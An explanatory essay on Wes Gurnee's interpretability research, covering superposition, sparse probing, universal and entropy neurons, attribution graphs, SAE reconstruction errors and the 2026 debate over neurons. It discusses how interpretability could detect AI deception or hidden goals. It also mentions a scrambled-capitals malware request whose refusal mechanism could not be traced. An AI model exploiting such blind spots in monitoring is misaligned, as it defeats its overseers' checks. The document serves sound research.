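# Wes Gurnee on neurons, features and what interpretability can deliver

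## Background: language models studied as biology

Wes Gurnee studies how large language models represent and process information. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude, is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The companies that make these models can inspect every number inside them but cannot explain most of what the models do. Interpretability researchers try to explain it. Gurnee works in the mechanistic branch of the field, which looks for the algorithms that a network has learned.

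Gurnee joined the third cohort of the MATS research programme in the winter of 2022–23, according to MATS's profile *Wes Gurnee*. He worked there under the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda on ways to extract concepts from networks that store them in overlapping form. He went on to finish a doctorate at MIT, where he worked with Dimitris Bertsimas and Max Tegmark. His thesis is dated February 2025. He then joined the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

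### The parts of a model

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from that list and adds its output back to it, so later layers can use what earlier ones computed. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. Feed-forward layers, or MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), process the information at each position separately.

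A neuron is one hidden unit in an MLP layer, and it outputs a single number for each token, called its activation. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole vector in a layer, or in the residual stream, on a given input.

"Feature" is harder to define. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which Gurnee led and wrote, uses the word for a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as "this text is in French", and notes that the field has no agreed definition. Later papers also use the word for properties of the model's own reasoning, such as the word it is about to produce. Researchers usually assume that a model represents a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly.

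Some neurons seem to respond to only one feature, and researchers call them monosemantic. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so interpretability requires more than labelling each neuron. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

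For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and three features to store: French text, computer code and chess. French sets the two neurons to (1, 0), code sets them to (0, 1), and chess sets them to (0.7, 0.7). To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's pattern, adds the two products, and tests whether the total exceeds 0.8. On a chess text, chess scores 0.98 while French and code score 0.7 each, so only chess passes. On a French text, French scores 1, chess 0.7 and code 0, so only French passes. The layer can store all three features this way, but the first neuron now responds to both French and chess, so no one-word label describes it correctly. Features can also be detected by mistake. A program with French comments sets the neurons to (1, 1), so chess scores 1.4 and passes even though the text isn't about chess. The scheme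 therefore works well only if features rarely occur together.

Researchers have two standard ways to recover features from a model's activations. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that reads a chosen property from the activations. For example, they can record activations for sentences in French and in other languages, then fit a classifier to tell them apart. To use a probe, researchers must decide in advance which property to look for. The other way is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few active entries in a large dictionary of features. Researchers don't choose these features in advance, but work out afterwards what each entry stands for. The reconstruction error is the part of the activation that the rebuilt copy misses.

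### The argument from biology

Researchers can study a language model as if it were an organism because engineers write the training algorithm but not the mechanisms it produces. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), an Anthropic paper with Jack Lindsey as lead author and Wes Gurnee as a core contributor, compares training to evolution. Evolution produces intricate organisms from simple principles, and a simple training procedure similarly produces intricate mechanisms for which no blueprint exists.

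An interpretability researcher can read every connection in a network, while a biologist struggles to record a handful of cells. But a full wiring diagram explains less than one might hope. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the worm *C. elegans* as an example. Biologists have mapped all of its neurons and their connections, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves. (Gurnee is one of five third co-authors on that paper, all credited with significant contributions to the writing.) Complete access to a network makes experiments much easier, but researchers still need to run them.

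So the researcher has to observe the model, then intervene to test what the observations suggest. Lindsey and colleagues emphasize observing first, with as few assumptions as possible, because a model may have learned a mechanism that nobody would think to test for. In their best example, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. They could easily have missed this if they had tested only their original guess. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the ending changed from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". When they suppressed both words and injected "green" at the line break, about 73% of the resampled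 lines ended in "green".

Lindsey and colleagues call interpretability a field "still in search of the right abstractions", and they think such a field finds them through descriptive case studies, as biology did. Gurnee had taken much the same position two years earlier. In the conclusion of *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, he and his coauthors hope to persuade readers that "ambitious interpretability", the attempt to understand whole models, is possible. They recommend an approach "more reminiscent of the natural sciences, such as biology or neuroscience" than of ordinary machine learning, where researchers typically try a change and see whether a score improves. They write that such research is hard to finish but easy to start, and they urge curious readers to start looking.

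Neuroscientists have long argued over whether a brain encodes a thing in a single dedicated cell (the standard example is a cell that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston), in a small subset of cells, or in the joint activity of a whole region. Gurnee and colleagues match these options to monosemantic neurons, superposition, and features that need a full layer, respectively. Their experiments on individual neurons found candidates for the first two. Gurnee later used the comparison in the title of his thesis, *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience* (2025), where he says the practical purpose of the work is to lay the groundwork for monitoring, controlling and aligning powerful AI systems.

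Neuroscience also supplies a warning that conflicts with some of the above. Gurnee and colleagues borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's view that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels, which they illustrate with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it might represent prices in decimal digits, add the least significant digits first and carry. At the implementation level, it does this with gears or silicon. None of these descriptions can replace the others. For deception by an AI system, each level raises a different research question. The computational question is what would count as lying for a language model and when it happens. The algorithmic question is how the model represents the truth alongside an intention to mislead, and how the two combine to determine the output. The implementation question is which layers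 and units carry those representations. Gurnee and colleagues judge that most interpretability work has gone into the implementation question, and that the computational question has had the least attention although it is perhaps the primary one. They cite Marr's remark that someone curious about bird flight should begin with aerodynamics rather than feathers.

Two of Gurnee's papers differ in emphasis. One recommends building a microscope and seeing what turns up, while the other recommends first working out what the system is doing and why. The two approaches are compatible in practice, since findings at one level narrow the search at another. Still, the second paper's warning matters, because a researcher can catalogue a model's parts thoroughly without having defined the behaviour they want to explain.

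### Tracing one answer

The main tool in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is the attribution graph, a diagram showing which learned features influenced which others on one prompt. The companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains how to build one. Gurnee was a core contributor to both papers.

The method begins with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. While an SAE reconstructs an activation, a transcoder predicts the MLP layers' output from the residual stream, again with only a few features active at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team used a transcoder with 30 million features. Substituting these features for the neurons gives a "replacement model" that people can hope to understand.

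The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt the team adds error nodes, which are correction terms equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the replacement's. They also copy the original model's attention patterns (which positions the model drew information from) and hold them fixed. The patched version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

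With attention fixed, one feature's influence on another is its activation times the weight of the connection between them. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, the arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" has a value of 1.5. A feature's total input is the sum of all the arrows into it. The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the software discards the minor ones. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about a fifth. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

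The team's introductory example is an unfinished sentence whose next word should be the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. The model might have memorised the sentence, or it might go through an intermediate step. In the graph, features for Dallas, with some help from features for the word "state", activate a group of features connected with Texas. Features for "capital" activate another group that raises the probability of naming a capital city. Together, the two groups raise the probability of "Austin", partly by a direct route and partly through features specific to that word. A shortcut also runs from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas, so both explanations are partly right.

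All of this describes the replacement model, so the team went back to the original to test it. They forced the Dallas features to minus two times their normal value. The name-a-capital features stayed mostly active, and the top answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), which are capitals of the wrong states. A more telling test was to leave the word "Dallas" in the prompt and swap only the middle step. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports the results:

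| Features put in place of "Texas" | Strength of the injection | Top answer |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

A memorised sentence seems unlikely to produce the answer Constantinople. The swaps from outside the United States needed four times the strength, however, and the authors suspect that those features fit less naturally into a circuit for American states. They also warn that part of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because the way they intervene guarantees some of the effects on other features. They trust changes to the model's actual answer most, which are the figures in the table.

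### How much the method misses

The authors say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though even this is hard to quantify precisely. The method fails in fairly predictable places. The team had not scaled it beyond about a hundred tokens, and long chains of internal reasoning lose information at each step. It also struggles to explain why a model did not do something, because the graphs show only active features.

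Fixed attention patterns leave another large gap. If a multiple-choice question asks what year the Second World War ended and option B is 1945, the graph shows information flowing from option B to the answer "B". It omits the interesting part, which is how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Error nodes feed into other nodes, but nothing feeds into them and nobody can say what they mean. Ameisen and colleagues call what these nodes represent "dark matter", and they measured it on a smaller 18-layer research model. Without the correction terms, their largest replacement model gave the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts (they had chosen prompts that the original got right without being very confident). On one representative prompt, features rather than errors supplied about 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered. A stricter score, which counts only explanations that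 run unbroken from the prompt to the answer, was 0.61. The method does far worse on unusual text. When the team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

A critic can therefore say that the Dallas and rabbit examples are cherry-picked, because the team tried many prompts and published only the ones that gave a clear picture. On this view, the examples give little reason to believe that the rest of the model works in a similar way.

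Lindsey and colleagues concede most of this. They call their examples "undoubtedly a biased sample" and present them as existence proofs, claims that a certain mechanism operates in a certain case. They did fix the labels and groupings of features before measuring the effect of an intervention. They also report that activating a feature for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline to answer, although according to the graph it should have. For systematic checks, they refer to the methods paper, where the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first one off. They hold that the best test of a method is the discoveries it leads to, as it was for the microscope.

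One solid case is enough to show that a language model can settle on a rhyme before writing the line, and the rabbit example is one. It would be just as real if the researchers had selected it from a hundred failures. But it doesn't show how often models plan this way. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and they cannot tell whether the other half involved no planning or the transcoder lacked the right features. The published cases also probably make the model look simpler than it is, because the method works best on short prompts with few steps. The researchers seem aware of this, and name massive complexity as their most consistent finding.

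In Gurnee's earlier paper, he and his colleagues addressed generality by testing for more than 100 features in seven models, the largest about a hundred times the size of the smallest. They thought their basic insights would probably carry over to the frontier models of the day. But all seven models came from one family, Pythia, and had the same training data, and the researchers admit that much of their analysis was ad hoc. They also looked at each feature fairly shallowly, while the later paper examines a single production model in depth, on a few dozen prompts at most.

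The gap matters a good deal for safety, where the useful claim is usually negative, such as that a model has no hidden goal or is not deceiving its users. Existence proofs cannot establish such claims. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that if they searched a model with their methods and found nothing wrong, this would be only a very modest reason to think it safe, since there would be a significant chance that they had just missed the problem.

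## What single neurons reveal

In 2023 and 2024, before he joined Anthropic, Gurnee led two papers on individual neurons, which are smaller units than learned features. The papers' results helped make the case for studying units other than neurons. In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early, so it matters exactly what the two papers measured.

Researchers can describe a neuron by what makes it fire or by its output. At each token, a feed-forward layer receives a vector x, and a neuron in that layer computes its activation a = σ(w_in · x + b). The input weights w_in pick out a pattern in x, b is a constant, and σ turns clearly negative totals into roughly zero. The neuron adds a × w_out to the residual stream. A neuron may fire on very different inputs, but its output always lies along the same line because w_out is fixed after training.

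### Sparse probing, step by step

An ordinary probe reads a whole layer, so it can show that the layer holds information about French, for example, but not which neurons carry it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues addressed this by limiting the probe to k neurons.

As with any probe, they labelled text for a property, recorded one layer's activations, fitted a classifier and scored it on unseen text. They did this for each layer, reducing k from 256 to 1. Trying every subset of thousands of neurons is infeasible, so they first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two classes. For small k, they then used an optimisation algorithm to find the provably best subset of these. For larger k, they repeatedly refitted the probe, dropping the neurons with the smallest weights each time.

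The score, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), combines precision P (the share of flagged cases that have the property) with recall R (the share of cases with the property that the probe flags). It equals 1 when both are perfect.

We learn most from how the score changes with k. In the invented example below, each neuron fires on four of seven phrases, and the probe has to pick out "social security".

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
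|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| prime factors | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| hot dog | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| real estate | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| trade union | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| side effect | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| magnetic field | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With neuron A alone, any cut-off that includes "social security" also includes three other phrases, so precision is 1/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.4. With A and B, "trade union" still can't be distinguished from "social security", and F1 is 0.67. With all three neurons, only "social security" has a sum above 2.5, so F1 is 1.

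Superposition would produce a score that rises like this, but so would other arrangements. Three neurons that each represent only one feature, "living", "female" or "plays soccer", would also identify living female soccer players only in combination. Or a model might have one neuron for each type of athlete, so a probe for "athlete" would need them all. Researchers can recognise this last case because only one of the neurons fires for any given person.

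### What the probes found in 2023

The seven Pythia models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The features fell into ten categories, including the language of a text, parts of speech, compound words, and facts about people, such as their occupation.

In the early layers, they looked for 21 compound words whose parts mean something different when separate. Many single neurons seemed to detect one compound almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. In their main example, on which the toy table above is modelled, three neurons from one layer all fired on "social security", but each also fired on many other things, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else they observed. This scheme suits phrases because only one two-word phrase can end at a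 given token, so the stored features rarely collide.

The weights provided a second line of evidence. An idealised model of superposition predicts neurons with large input weights and strongly negative constants, which keep a neuron silent unless the input matches well. This pattern was much stronger in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest.

In the middle layers, by contrast, the team found neurons that each seemed to track one broad context, such as French text, patent documents or code in the language Go. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model fired on the word "return" only when it appeared in Go code, although many programming languages use that word. When the researchers fixed the French neuron of the smallest model at zero, the model's prediction error rose by 8% on average on French text but hardly at all on other text. In the largest model, silencing one such neuron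 raised the error by only 0.2%.

Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but this varied by feature. As models grew, programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect from a few neurons, parts of speech and compound words barely changed, and some very simple text features became harder. Gurnee and his coauthors suggest two opposing effects: larger models can dedicate neurons to rarer features, but they can also split a broad feature into finer ones. A small model might use one neuron for words in capitals, where a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and people shouting online. A probe for "all capitals" would then need more neurons in the larger model.

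Much of the paper is about how easily a researcher can misread a neuron. The usual shortcut is to look at the twenty passages that activate it most. For one neuron in the smallest model, 16 of the top 20 passages out of 10 billion tokens had German words beginning with "Schönhe", but the neuron also fires on many other phrases that this list doesn't reveal. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. Its score was still high because the random comparison text contained so few headings. A supposed hockey neuron looked more like a Canada neuron. Even for the French neuron, Gurnee and his coauthors say that proving it monosemantic is extremely difficult, because it would require defining French and then ruling out every rare exception.

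### Neurons that recur across models

If repeated training runs produce the same neuron, that neuron probably does something fundamental. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues tested how often this happens. Gurnee led the project, did most of the analysis and wrote most of the paper.

Gurnee's team took five models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. They computed how closely each neuron's activations correlated with those of every neuron in the other four models over 100 million tokens, and kept the best match in each model. Some neurons will match by luck, so the team also measured correlations with random mixtures of neurons as a baseline. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation beat the baseline by more than 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. By this test, 1.23%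 of neurons in GPT2-medium were universal, 1.26% in a small Pythia model, and 4.16% in GPT2-small.

Most of the universal neurons were easy to describe, and the team sorted them into families. Neurons in the most common family fire on one particular word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a neuron that fires on the letter itself and, less strongly, on words that start with it. Other neurons respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical form, or a topic such as places in Japan.

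The team also sorted neurons by their effect on the model's predictions. In the second half of the network, many neurons raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. Neurons that lower the probability of such a set become much more common near the very end of the network. Oddly, these suppressors fire most often when the next token does belong to the set. The team guesses that combining several neurons with independent errors, some raising the probability and others lowering it, gives a better-calibrated estimate.

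One neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium appears to control how certain the model is about the next token. It has some of the largest weights in the model but almost no direct effect on any token's score. Before computing the scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its spread, so a neuron that writes a large vector in a direction the scoring step ignores will shrink everything else. Suppose two tokens have scores of 4 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 98%. If the neuron halves both scores, that probability drops to 88%, but the first token is still more likely. When the researchers forced this neuron to higher values, the model generally became less certain while the ranking of tokens barely changed. A partner neuron, writing in nearly the opposite direction, made the model more certain. The researchers called these entropy neurons, but warned that the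 real mechanism may be more complicated, because raising the first one sometimes had the reverse effect.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which Gurnee co-authored, reports entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters. It also describes neurons that move a model's prediction towards or away from each token's general frequency.

Despite these readable neurons, Gurnee and colleagues took the low percentages of universal neurons as further evidence that, for most of what a network does, the single neuron is the wrong thing to study. The inputs to non-universal neurons gave some support for this view, since they roughly followed a bell curve, without the rare, strong peaks one expects from a neuron with a specific trigger. But the measurements don't fully establish the conclusion, because two models could divide the same subject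 matter differently, and a neuron with no close match in other models may still have a clear role in its own.

### The return to neurons in 2026

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap cite the 2023 paper, along with other work showing that one neuron fires on many unrelated inputs, among the reasons the field moved away from neurons. They study what a neuron adds to the model's output. To interpret the vector a neuron writes, they use the J-lens, a method for listing the words a vector disposes the model to say, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

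One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by what activates it, the neuron seems to respond to unrelated topics, but it has the same effect in both prompts, adding "John".

That is compatible with what Gurnee's team reported. They define a polysemantic neuron only by the inputs it fires on, and the John neuron still meets that definition. But the finding weakens the inference that a neuron that fires on unrelated things has no simple description.

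It fits less well with superposition. If one neuron helps store both "social security" and "prime factors", its fixed output vector should carry some of each meaning, and unrelated concepts should appear together fairly often. The tension is real, but it may not refute superposition. The 2023 paper placed most superposition in the first quarter of the layers, where a neuron's output may serve mainly as input to later layers. A method that translates vectors into words the model might say could easily miss a mixture there.

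Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenge the practical case for moving away from neurons. They report that explanations built from neurons are as sparse as those built from SAE features, and that a circuit of about a hundred neurons handles subject-verb agreement. This contradicts the 2024 conclusion about the right unit of analysis but not the 2024 data, because how many neurons have a counterpart in another model is a separate question from how many a task needs.

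Gurnee and colleagues concluded in 2023 that superposition is important to the success of models, and that attempts to remove it would probably just hide it or produce uncompetitive models. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire takes a directly conflicting view. His October 2026 paper, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the standard evidence for superposition. Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose last layer had seemed almost unreadable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggest that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job.

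Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% depends on the thresholds chosen, including how weak an activation still counts. The vision results also can't settle what happens in a language model. But the essay suggests a good test for the "social security" neurons, which is whether anything later in the model uses their combination. In the best-known example of superposition, an image network seemed to spread a car feature across dog neurons, but Cammarata now objects that nothing later in the network uses that combination. Gurnee's team showed that a researcher can identify "social security" by adding up three neurons. Their evidence that the model also combines them this way is mostly indirect and comes from the weights.

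In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the role they played in the network, and found that most neurons have a single or dominant role. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

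This partly answers the 2023 warning about looking only at top activations, because a researcher loses little by ignoring weak activations if they hardly affect the model. The warning about comparison text still applies. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, but the paper-title neuron also scored above 0.95 on that kind of test. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

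Rare inputs matter most for safety. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers wanted to use interpretability to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that fits ordinary text may be of little use in such situations.

The sparsity figure also depends on the model and the counting method. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compared 23 open models at the same 2.9% rise in error. Within each family of conventional models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the count per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the Qwen model that Goodfire tested, Tigges and colleagues had left untouched a block that processes every token. When the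 count included that block, the model needed 12% of its active neurons. So even if every neuron has a clear label, a full account of one token in a large model would have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons.

Neurons are already useful for narrower jobs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons usually detect harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These neurons can also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, without extra training.

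Both sides of this dispute can cite Gurnee. Tigges and colleagues place the 2024 paper among the work that kept treating neurons as a meaningful unit, and its study of what neurons write anticipates the 2026 approach. But Gurnee and coauthors also suggested that future work repeat the experiments on a learned dictionary, as "more likely to contain the true model features", and the Anthropic papers Gurnee contributed to in 2025 built their circuits from learned features.

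## Why sparse autoencoders fall short, and the turn to geometry

Learned features are useful units of analysis only if they match variables the model uses. Gurnee raised doubts about whether they do in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, a post he wrote alone in March 2024, a year before the Anthropic circuit papers. His later work on curved representations suggests one reason the match is imperfect.

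### What an SAE optimises

Let x be an activation, x̂ the SAE's copy of it, and f₁, f₂ and so on the strengths of the SAE's features. Training looks for the SAE that minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

on average over a large body of text. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many features, and λ sets how costly. The two terms pull against each other. Suppose one feature of strength f has to rebuild an activation of length 1, and λ is 0.2. The total (1 − f)² + 0.2f is smallest at f = 0.9, so the copy comes out 10% too short. Researchers call this shrinkage.

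Gurnee argues that both terms are stand-ins. Researchers want to find the variables that cause the model's behaviour, but they train for short distances and few features because those are easy to optimise. To test the copy more directly, he put it in place of the activation, ran the rest of the model, and measured the KL divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities. If the copy is faithful, the divergence should be small.

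Distance can mislead because two copies of an activation can be equally far from the original but affect the model's output differently. Suppose the activation is (5, 5) and the later layers use only the first number. They double it and subtract 8 to get one token's score, while the only other token always scores 0. The first token then has a score of 2 and a probability of 88%. The copies (5, 4) and (4, 5) are both at distance 1 from the original. With (5, 4), the probability stays at 88% and the KL divergence is zero. With (4, 5), the probability falls to 50% and the KL divergence is 0.33.

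### The 2024 experiment and the replies

Gurnee ran this test on GPT-2 small with 2 million tokens of text, using SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained on the residual stream. For each activation, he also drew a random point at the same distance from it as the SAE's copy. The copies produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times higher than the random points did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the output of attention heads, the KL divergence was 0.9 to 1.7 times that of the random points.

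Shrinkage was not the cause. When Gurnee kept the original direction and changed only the length to match the copy's, the predictions hardly moved.

He had replaced the activation at every position, so another possible explanation was that an SAE's errors at neighbouring tokens reinforce one another, while random errors cancel. To test this, he replaced the activation at only the 32nd token in each of 16,000 passages and followed the predictions over the next 16 tokens. All the effects shrank, but the copy's KL divergence was still more than twice the random point's at the 32nd and 33rd tokens, except at the 33rd in layer 11.

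The damage varied widely. Gurnee compared individual copies with 500 random points each, and many did no more damage than a typical random point, while many others did far more. Tokens whose copies did a lot of damage in one layer tended to have the same problem in others, but rare tokens were no worse than common ones. Gurnee said he did not know why any of this happened, but his first guess was that random points were a bad baseline. If a model with 1,000 dimensions uses only 500 of them, about half of a random error's squared length falls in the unused dimensions and has no effect.

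One commenter thought the result might even count in favour of SAEs. The commenter argued that later layers respond to an activation along certain feature directions and filter out small disturbances as noise. An SAE that had learned the right directions but got the strengths slightly wrong would concentrate its error on a few features, which would do more harm than a random error spread thinly over all directions. Gurnee liked the argument but replied that it predicts bad results for every copy, whereas his results were much more mixed.

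Another commenter ran a partial replication on the attention and MLP outputs of the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M. In GPT-2's first attention layer, random errors did more damage than the SAE, the reverse of Gurnee's main finding. These errors were large, and the commenter thought both results were probably right, with SAEs doing less damage than random errors when errors are large and more when they are small. The commenter had not yet tested the residual stream, where Gurnee found the biggest gap.

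Lee and Heimersheim (2024) gave the most important reply in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They reproduced the original result, which used a baseline of moving the activation in a purely random direction. They then replaced that baseline with moving the activation along the difference between two other activations, either real ones or artificial ones with the same overall statistics. Such a difference should be a mixture of directions the model uses. SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful against this new baseline. The two were nearly equal in layer 6, though the comparison varied considerably by layer.

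So "pathological" was probably too strong a word, but matching the new baseline is still a poor result. If an SAE's copy does about as much harm as a random mixture of real features, then training has not made the SAE any better at preserving what matters than at preserving what doesn't. Gurnee's advice to test an SAE by its effect on the model's predictions still holds, because distance alone is a poor guide.

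In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted linear maps to predict SAE errors from activations in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The maps predicted roughly half of the error vector (15% to 72%, depending on the SAE), and predicted the error's size even better. The predictable part may contain features that a larger SAE would learn. The unpredictable part is more worrying because, in the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew at a fixed level of sparsity. It also raised the model's prediction error in proportion to its own size. Larger SAEs struggled mostly with the same passages as smaller ones. If these trends hold, making SAEs larger won't be enough to remove the error.

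### SAE evaluation in 2025 and 2026

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log, warns again about the distance measure and recommends judging SAEs mainly by the model's behaviour, as Gurnee did. The usual score, R², is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. If the variation grows from 10 to 40 while the error grows from 2 to 4, R² rises from 0.8 to 0.9 although the error has doubled. In the log's experiments, R² was inflated in this way in the middle layers of larger models, where the SAE's copies of the activations preserved behaviour less well. The study is small, but the same thing can happen in any model.

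Theory also gives reasons to doubt SAEs. Zhang, Wang and Wang (ICLR 2026) derived conditions under which an SAE recovers the true features when superposition holds. They found that standard SAEs generally shrink or lose the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. In Anthropic's attribution graphs, the error nodes contain whatever the learned features miss.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts lie on curves and surfaces, which an SAE has to approximate with straight directions. This could explain several familiar complaints about SAEs. Two training runs may divide the same curve in different places and so appear to give conflicting results. Strengthening one feature may push the activation off the curve, and a label for one piece may make little sense without the others. One of Gurnee's guesses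 in 2024 was similar, and his examples were space and time, both of which he had already studied.

### Maps and circles

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark looked for a map of the world inside Llama-2 models. They gave the models tens of thousands of names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines, and recorded the activation at the last token of each. Then they trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters:

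| Names | R² of the linear probe | Ranking error, region or period included in training | Ranking error, region or period left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

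The last two columns address an objection that the researchers raised themselves. The model might know only which country each place is in, and the probe could learn the coordinates of each country and produce a decent map that exists only in the probe. So they left out whole countries, states, boroughs, decades or years when training the probe, then tested it on those. For each name, the ranking error is the share of other names that the probe places closer to that name's true location than it places the name itself. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe did almost as well on left-out dates, but it did worse on left-out places and was close to guessing for New York. It tended to put left-out countries in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong spot.

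Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates. They found stronger evidence in individual neurons whose weights resembled the probe's direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, fixing one "time neuron" at different values changed the predicted decade of a song, a film and a book.

More complicated probes barely improved the scores, so the authors described the representations as linear. But a probe can read a linear scale from a structure that isn't linear, and they suspected that the model used a "discretized hierarchical mesh", in which it locates a place by combining nearby reference points at several scales. They suggested using SAEs to find this mesh.

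Some quantities don't fit on a straight scale. Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is, so the natural shape for the week is a circle, with day d at (cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7). "Two days later" is then the same rotation from any starting day. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud, Gurnee and colleagues searched for such shapes.

They first defined a two-dimensional feature as more than two ordinary ones if it could not be split into two statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that never occur together, as dog breeds might be. To find candidates, they grouped SAE features with similar directions and plotted what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, groups for days, months and years formed circles in calendar order.

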